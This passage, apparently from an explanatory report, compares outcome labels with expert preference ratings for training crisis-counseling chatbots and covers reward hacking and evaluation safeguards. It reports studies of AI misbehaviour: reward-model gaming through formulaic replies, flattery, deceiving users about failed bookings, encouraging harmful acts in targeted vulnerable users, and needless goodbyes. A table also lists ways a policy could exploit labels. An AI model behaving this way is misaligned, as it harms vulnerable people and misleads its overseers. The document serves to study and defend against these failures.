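| Zhang and colleagues, PsyCoPref | Which of two clearly different replies is better | about 0.74 |
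| Wang and colleagues, PEER | Which reply is better, or both or neither | 0.56 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight broad qualities, from 1 to 5 | 0.15 |

The figures marked "about" are raw percentages corrected for chance agreement, assuming that the better reply was equally likely to appear first or second. The correction matters because two people choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which examines how AI researchers report agreement, notes that the well-known figure of 72 to 77% agreement among the people who rated OpenAI's early InstructGPT replies is not corrected for chance.

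Ratings therefore seem dependable for obvious differences in quality and for well-defined behaviors. They are much less dependable for the overall merit of a reply to someone in danger. Even with the VERA-MH form, two clinicians who disagreed were most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Clinicians can also agree that a chatbot asked about suicide but not know whether the question helped.

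### The two signals side by side

| | Outcome label | Preference rating |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The texter, the counselor or a program reading the texter's words | A clinician, a paid annotator or, very often, a language model |
| What one label covers | Every reply in a conversation | One reply compared with another |
| Cost | Very little once a service collects surveys | A few dollars from an expert, far less from a model |
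| Delay | Until the conversation ends, or weeks for a follow-up | Minutes |
| Noise | Everything else that affected the ending | Differences between judges |
| Bias | Hard cases, politeness and texters who skip the survey | Beliefs that judges share, and a liking for long or polished replies |
| Rare dangerous cases | Few, and often without a label | Available on demand, but experts disagree most about them |
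| Replies nobody has sent | Cannot be judged directly | Can be judged |

Low cost alone is not a good enough reason to use outcome labels, because a large AI company could easily afford preference ratings from therapists. Each PsyCoPref therapist received $1,500, at roughly $60 an hour. If each of them judged all 400 pairs in the study, a comparison cost at most $3.75. At that rate, one therapist could label all 34,329 training pairs for about $129,000.

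More data reduces the noise in outcome labels but doesn't remove bias from preference ratings. Suppose one reply leads to a good ending 60% of the time and another 50% of the time. A trial that randomly chose between them would need about 775 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If experts preferred the better reply 70% of the time, a study of their ratings would need only about 47 independent comparisons. But if they preferred the worse reply 70% of the time, 47 comparisons would support the wrong answer just as strongly. More ratings would only increase confidence in that answer, while more randomized outcomes would correct it.

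Preference ratings have an advantage over outcome labels for rare dangers because developers can write the cases they need. Bentley and colleagues, for example, designed simulated users with risk levels from none to immediate. Crisis Text Line sends no survey after calling emergency services, so those conversations have no survey label. The advantage depends on developers including such cases, and only 529 of PsyCoPref's messages, or 2%, concern a crisis or safety.

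### When the texter and the expert disagree

Suppose a texter writes, "honestly everyone would be better off without me." Two possible replies are "That sounds like such a heavy thing to carry around" and "Are you thinking about killing yourself?"

The VERA-MH rubric requires at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts in such a case, and rates not asking as having high potential for harm. GPT-4o applied the rubric to the 90 simulated conversations, and half failed this requirement. But the question makes this texter feel like a case to be processed. She writes "wow ok" and leaves. The disengagement rule counts the conversation as a failure, and if she answers the survey, she marks it as unhelpful. With the sympathetic reply, she might have stayed, felt better and given a good rating without the counselor ever learning whether she had a plan.

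In a hypothetical group of 100 texters who send that message, five have a plan to kill themselves. Asking the question lowers the number who find the conversation helpful from 88 to 84, but raises the number of plans the counselor learns of from one to four. A model trained on helpfulness would learn to stop asking. The benefit goes to the three people whose plans would otherwise be missed, and even their labels might not reflect it, because someone who has just had to discuss a suicide plan may not leave feeling better.

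These numbers are invented, and texters may not generally dislike the question. In Althoff and colleagues' data, more successful counselors checked for suicidal thoughts slightly more often in their first replies. The two signals could still conflict for some texters or wordings, and a developer has to decide in advance which one should take priority.

### Ways to combine them

#### Using outcomes to check the judges

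A service that randomly offers counselors one of two drafts could also ask several judges which draft they prefer. For judge *j*, it would calculate

Δ*ⱼ* = P(good ending | *j*'s preferred draft offered) − P(good ending | the other draft offered)

If Δ*ⱼ* stays near zero over many conversations, that judge's preferences reveal little about how texters will feel. The service could then recalibrate the judges by fitting

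P(good ending) = σ( *b*(*x*) + Σ*ⱼ* *aⱼ* · *qⱼ*(*x*, *y*) )

where *qⱼ* is judge *j*'s score for the reply, *aⱼ* is the weight that score deserves, and *b*(*x*) reflects how hard the case looked beforehand. If *aⱼ* is 0.4, one extra point from that judge goes with odds of a good ending about 1.5 times as high. The experience of real texters would then determine how much weight to give a psychiatrist who stresses safety and one who stresses seeking help, which seems better than simply averaging them.

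The weakness is that the judges' weights don't account for anything the outcome label fails to measure. For example, a judge who insists on asking about suicide could receive a negative weight because texters dislike the question. The service would also need the random offers to prevent confounding in the weights.

#### Adding the two scores

A developer could instead train the policy on a weighted sum,

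*r*(*x*, *y*) = α · *p*(*x*, *y*) + (1 − α) · *q*(*x*, *y*)

where *p* is the predicted chance of a good ending, *q* is the expert score on a scale from 0 to 1, and α sets the balance. This is easy to use, but a reply can make up for a safety failure by pleasing the texter. Suppose the direct question has *p* = 0.60 and *q* = 0.90, while the sympathetic reply has *p* = 0.85 and *q* = 0.40. At α = 0.5, the question wins by 0.75 to 0.63. At α = 0.7, the sympathetic reply wins by 0.72 to 0.69. The decision to ask about suicide would depend on whether someone had set α above or below two-thirds, probably with other conversations in mind.

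*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) subtracts penalties for bad behavior from a reward model's score. This method also lets a high score offset bad behavior, unless the penalties are very large.

#### Using ratings as limits

The safest combination is probably to let outcomes choose only among replies that meet the experts' requirements:

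*r*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*, *y*) if the reply passes every required check, and −1 if it fails any

Because *p* is never below 0, every acceptable reply scores higher than every unacceptable one, no matter how much texters might like the unacceptable one. In the VERA-MH rubric, the worst item similarly determines the rating, so warmth can't make up for a dangerous omission.

This approach depends on how good the checks are. The four language models that Bentley and colleagues tested as judges missed 15% to 23% of the clinicians' consensus ratings of high potential for harm. A policy could learn to write the kinds of harmful reply that such a judge misses. The checks also have to account for the conversation so far. If every reply had to ask about suicide, the model would keep repeating the question, which the VERA-MH rubric penalizes.

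Experts would also have to agree on what to require, so the list should be short and specific. Outcomes could then settle questions on which experts have no firm view. For example, a service could randomly offer counselors either "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" or "Sometimes people who feel like a burden think about suicide. Is that happening for you?" Both are direct questions about suicide, and the service could compare how many texters answered and stayed in the conversation after each.

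## Overfitting, reward hacking and the tests that reveal them

A reward model makes mistakes whether a developer builds it from outcome labels, preference ratings or both. Some mistakes come from overfitting, which means learning accidental patterns in the training data. For example, if one excellent counselor always signs off with "sending you a big wave", a reward model trained on her conversations may learn that the phrase predicts a good outcome, even though it doesn't when other counselors use it. The developer can find this mistake by testing the model on other counselors' conversations.

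Reward hacking can happen even if the reward model passes that test. It begins when a developer trains a policy to raise the score and the policy stops writing ordinary replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training can concentrate on the replies whose scores are most inflated. Those replies rarely appear in existing conversations, so a reward model can be badly wrong about them and still be accurate on average.

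### How selection magnifies mistakes

Suppose a reply's score is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow the same bell curve centered on zero. A language model writes 16 replies, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

The highest of 16 random draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, by a formula that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, sets out. The score combines two equal sources of variation, so its standard deviation is √2, or 1.41 times that of true quality. The winning score therefore averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the share of this that is real. If *X* is the true quality, *Z* the error and *s* the score, then

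E[*X* | *s*] = *s* · Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*))

Here the share is one half, so 1.25 units of the winning reply's 2.5-unit lead over the average are real and the other 1.25 are luck. A developer who could see true quality would have picked a reply 1.77 units better than average.

The winning reply is still good. Independent errors of this kind make selection less effective, but never worse than choosing at random. Gao and colleagues point out that true quality should then keep rising with the score, but in their experiments it rose at first and later fell. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) suggests that the errors were not independent, and that whatever inflated the scores also made the replies worse.

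A small change to the example produces such a fall. Suppose one reply in a hundred cheerfully says that the texter is doing much better. These replies are on average two units worse than the others, but the reward model overrates them by six.

| Errors | Replies to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Independent | 400 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
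| Cheerful replies overrated | 16 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Cheerful replies overrated | 400 | 5.4 | −0.5 |

A set of 16 replies usually contains no cheerful one, but a set of 400 contains about four, and one of those is usually selected. The developer sees the score nearly double, while the replies become worse than they would be without selection.

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern by letting a large reward model stand in for human judgment and training smaller ones to imitate it. When they selected the best of *n* replies, true quality followed

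*R* = *d*(α − β*d*), with *d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

where *d* measures how far selection has moved from the model's usual replies. It is 1.35 for the best of 16 and 2.23 for the best of 400. Quality peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone.

More training data and larger reward models both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model was disappointing because it worked much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

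### The model that began most replies with "Okay"

Preference ratings from experts do not prevent reward hacking. In October 2026 Baldo and colleagues, most of them at the health company Sword Health, trained a counseling model using a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences. The counseling model was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, already fine-tuned for clinical appropriateness, and it trained for 200 steps. In each step it wrote 16 replies to each of 32 conversation histories, and training favored replies that scored above the average for the same history.

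The researchers used MindEval to check whether the replies were really improving. In this benchmark, one language model plays a patient for ten turns, and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of training, while the reward kept rising.

By the end, about 60% of the replies to new conversations opened with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. Replies grew longer and often ended by offering the person two options. The score for natural, unformulaic communication fell the most, from 3.29 to 2.52. Scores on the other four criteria fell by 0.12 to 0.25 points.

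In one conversation, someone worried about a sick grandfather wrote that praying was all they could do about stress. The trained model's reply consisted of "Okay, I hear you", a list of the person's troubles, and a question about whether they wanted to discuss something else or keep going. The reply is harmless, but getting one like it after another would be tiresome.

#### Penalties that change during training

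Baldo and colleagues' remedy was to look for such habits while training was still going on. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 recent replies with their scores and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor. It could add one new penalty to a list each time. A smaller model checked every reply against the list, and the reward became

*r* = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties the reply triggers)

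The list gained 20 penalties over the run, for habits such as asking several questions at once or telling people what they had realized before they said it themselves. A penalty was removed when no reply in a step triggered it.

With these penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84, 0.45 points above the ordinary run's final score. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have gained 0.30 of those points, but a developer would need a measure other than the reward to find that peak.

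Two other language models rated the same conversations and found similar differences, but no real person took part in them, and the judgment of which habits were bad came from a language model. One penalty applies to tentative remarks such as "tell me if this misses the mark". Althoff and colleagues found that more successful counselors hedged more, so this penalty might remove something that helps texters.

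The researchers tried two other remedies. They let the policy hold several turns of conversation with a simulated patient, so that the reward model had the earlier replies as input and could detect repetition. The benchmark score still rose and then fell. They also added about 15,000 pairs to the reward model's original 30,000 to train it to penalize the habits already discovered, but the policy then exploited the reward model through mostly different habits.

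The original reward model chose the preferred reply in 78.5% of test pairs and the retrained one in 78.6%, but neither figure predicted the decline. *Echo-N1* (2025) likewise found that test accuracy poorly predicted how reward models for empathetic conversation behaved in training.

### How a policy could exploit outcome labels

Outcome labels would create other temptations. The table lists some that follow from how the labels work.

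| Outcome label | How a policy could raise it | What the texter could lose |
|---|---|---|
| No disengagement | Keep asking one more question so that the texter stays | Sleep, or the chance to call a friend |
| Helpfulness rating | Agree, flatter and ask whether the chat has helped | An honest second opinion |
| "Less suicidal" in the survey | Mention that serious risk may bring the police | The freedom to admit danger |
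| Rising emotional valence | Cheer, and ask about happy memories | A direct question about suicide |
| LLM judge's score for the ending | List the progress made and wait for a polite "thank you" | A conversation that ends when the texter is ready |

A policy could also avoid the disengagement label without keeping texters engaged. The rule in *Hanging in the Balance* depends on check-ins and unanswered questions, so a policy that never checked in or asked a question would never trigger it, even if every texter left. This hardly matters when the rule labels human counselors' conversations, because counselors have no reason to change how they write to avoid it.

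*Position* (2026) argues that labels which reward affirmation teach models to confuse emotional support with endorsement. Suppose a texter writes that his friends are all secretly against him. A reply such as "That sounds frightening" supports him, while "You're right not to trust them" confirms a belief that may be false. He might rate either reply as helpful, and perhaps the second more highly.

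### What happened when developers trained on approval

No model has been trained by reinforcement learning on real crisis outcomes, so the closest evidence comes from training on users' approval, which resembles a helpfulness rating.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and approved of replies that supported the idea. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged these users to go ahead.

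The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond this way. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored no worse than before training.

Williams and colleagues also found that mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harm only a little. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in a booking task, where the model had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, training on the filtered data taught it to talk users out of booking instead. The users were language models following instructions, so the study shows that such targeting is possible but not how often it would happen.

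#### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Its training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, so the user feedback was probably not the only cause.

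OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later wrote that this "was the wrong call". Its release checks did not include a test for flattery. It has since promised to block releases over behavior problems even when test results are good.

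#### Hearts and goodbyes

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. At first, their reward model predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier chatbots not trained to earn them, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users.

Training combined three rewards, for hearts from users, helpfulness and safety. In a randomized test with real users, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. It also became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and scored 16% lower on the helpfulness reward. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not asked to leave.

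The goodbyes came from the training data, in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. People often give hearts as they finish a conversation. Per 100,000 messages, the trained model gained about 28 hearts and added about 2,080 messages containing "bye".

In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a user said the day was going badly. One reply asked "What's on your mind?", but the reward model gave a higher score to a reply that left out this question and offered a list of resources instead. In crisis counseling, a label that measures distress in the texter's next message could also reward replies that leave out such questions.

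#### Later findings

People can also rate worse advice more highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to either a flattering chatbot or a more balanced one about a conflict. Those who used the flattering chatbot rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. Such a chat would count as a success in a survey sent when it ended.

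*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for Meta's chatbot characters. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. The team also built models to predict user behavior, including whether a user would reply again within ten minutes, which is much like a disengagement label.

Nie and colleagues decided that these predictors were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up during the closing thanks and good wishes, and to skip it after a clarifying question. The predictors also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed before the reply, which is the same confounding that affects crisis conversations. They now use the predictors only to help choose fine-tuning examples, which limits how far the model can exploit them.

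Their twelfth version failed even though annotators' preferences were its main reward. On real users' conversations, a reward model scored its replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but on conversations from internal testing it did so in only 43.7%. When the company released this version to some of its users, one measure of engagement fell by 2.9% and another barely moved. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. Engagement would be a poor goal for a crisis service, but an unusually high score can be a warning there too.

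### Tests to run before anyone relies on the model

#### New counselors, later periods and other services

A developer should set aside all conversations by some counselors before training anything, including the forecaster and any simulated texter. Splitting conversations at random puts the same counselors in both the training and test data, so a reward model can do well by recognizing their habits. A clear drop in accuracy on counselors the model has never seen is the sign of overfitting.

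Later conversations are a harder test. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on preferences collected up to September 2024 and tested it on batches from the following months:

| Batch | Accuracy on existing conversations | Accuracy on live chats with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024, included in training | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 50.3% |
| November 2024 | 55.8% | 50.0% |
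| December 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% |

Within a month, the model's predictions on live chats were no better than chance. A crisis service changes more slowly than a new chatbot product, but Crisis Text Line has halved its volunteer training since the conversations in the Cornell studies. A developer could, for instance, train on conversations up to 2022 and test on each later year separately.

The most demanding test is to try the reward model on conversations from a second service, though a poor result doesn't always mean the model has overfitted. A model trained on an American text line may also do badly on Dutch chats because Dutch texters need something different or because the two services ask different survey questions. Whatever the reason, the developer shouldn't use it on the Dutch chats without retraining.

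#### Endings that give the answer away

Data leakage occurs when a model's input contains the answer it is supposed to predict. In crisis conversations, the last few messages often contain the answer, so *Hanging in the Balance* removed the last three turns of each conversation.

Removing the last three turns may not be enough, so a developer could remove the last three, six and then ten, and measure accuracy each time. Accuracy will naturally fall somewhat, because early messages contain less information. If it falls to near chance once the goodbyes are gone, the model was mostly recognizing endings.

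Another test adds a goodbye where it doesn't belong. Suppose a texter has just written "i havent told anyone this before". The developer compares the reward model's scores for "Thank you for trusting me with that. What happened?" and "Thank you for trusting me with that. Take care tonight!" If the second scores higher, a policy trained on this reward model will probably learn to end conversations early.

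#### A measure that played no part in training

Without MindEval, Baldo and colleagues would have seen only a rising reward. A developer who trains on helpfulness ratings could similarly track disengagement and suicidal feelings, and stop training when the predicted rating keeps rising but these other measures stop improving or get worse.

The second measure should have different weaknesses from the first. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models learned to get higher scores from a small LLM judge by writing very long replies and repeating themselves needlessly. This worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was not used in training. But a stronger judge still reads the same transcript, whereas follow-up interviews with texters would be much harder for a policy to influence with a warm ending.

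#### Separate results for each group

An average can improve while a small group does much worse. For example, 86% of texters might find conversations helpful before training. If the figure afterwards is 40% for a vulnerable 2% of texters and 88% for everyone else, the overall figure rises to 87%. A random sample of 500 conversations would include only about ten from the harmed group.

Developers should collect enough test cases from each group, including young teenagers, people at high risk of suicide, and speakers of dialects that automatic labels misread. A large gap in results between groups, or worse results for any one group, would be a reason to stop.

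Even this would not have caught the behavior in Williams and colleagues' experiment, because the users whom the model harmed approved of it and would have rated it highly. When texters belong to groups that may be easy to influence, someone else has to judge whether the replies were good for them.

#### Experts who read the highest-scoring replies

Inflated scores are mostly among the highest, so a random sample of replies is an inefficient way to find them. A developer could have the policy write 16 replies to each of 200 conversation histories and ask clinicians to review the highest-scoring reply to each history. Mixing in replies by human counselors, without saying which are which, would show whether the clinicians prefer the model's.

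The clinicians should also read many of the model's replies in one sitting, because repeated habits, such as opening with "Okay", are hard to notice in a single reply. Other warning signs are repeated compliments, early goodbyes, and mentions of relief that the texter never expressed. OpenAI's experience suggests that the developer should decide beforehand that the clinicians' doubts can stop a release.

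#### Whether the model still notices danger

Outcome training could make a model slower to ask about suicide, so crisis detection needs its own test. Average accuracy is a poor measure of crisis detection. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk among text-based crisis counseling* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that classified chats from SafeUT, a service in the western United States, as lower or higher risk. The model had a 90% chance of ranking a random higher-risk chat above a random lower-risk one, but it missed 38% of the higher-risk chats.

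In 1,000 chats at that service, about 147 would be higher risk. The model would catch 91, miss 56, and raise 61 false alarms. A model that called every chat lower risk would be right 85% of the time. Newer language models recognize distress much better than this 2023 system, but the same arithmetic applies to any uncommon danger.

The labels came from the counselors who had handled the chats and were not always reliable. Broadbent and colleagues had a team reread 32 chats that the model had supposedly missed, and the team judged 15 to be lower risk than labeled. Of 33 supposed false alarms, 20 contained some discussion of suicide. A test set therefore needs labels from several clinicians.

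A model that writes replies also has to act on what it detects. The developer could give it the same veiled and open statements of suicidal intent before and after outcome training, then count how often its replies include a direct question about suicide and how often they connect the person to specific help. If either number falls, the new version has failed, no matter how much texters' predicted ratings have improved.

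### Trials in stages

Even a model that passes every test has been tested only on past and invented conversations. A service could begin with a silent trial, in which the model drafts replies during live conversations but nobody sees the drafts until supervisors review them after the conversation ends. The texter receives only what the counselor writes, so a bad draft does no harm.

Next, a few experienced counselors could see the drafts and edit or reject them, with a supervisor reading every conversation. The service should record what counselors do with drafts that supervisors consider poor. If counselors send most of them unchanged, their review gives little protection.

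The service could then offer drafts in a random subset of conversations. It should judge the results by at least one outcome not used in training. It should also set the stopping rules in advance, before anyone is attached to the results.

Rare failures determine how long each stage has to last. If a service sees no serious failure in *n* conversations, the highest failure rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is about

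3 / *n*

After 300 conversations without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%. After 3,000, it could still be 0.1%, which would mean 1,500 serious failures a year at a service that handles 1.5 million conversations annually. A small trial can therefore justify a somewhat larger one under the same supervision, but not removing the supervisors.

Each stage also produces outcome labels for conversations in which the model helped write the replies, and a developer can use these labels to correct the reward model. When Nie and colleagues added their December 2024 batch to the training data, accuracy on live chats from that batch rose from 54.6% to 66.9%. But Baldo and colleagues found that a corrected reward model can have new weaknesses, so the service should repeat the tests and at least the early stages of the trial after every retraining.
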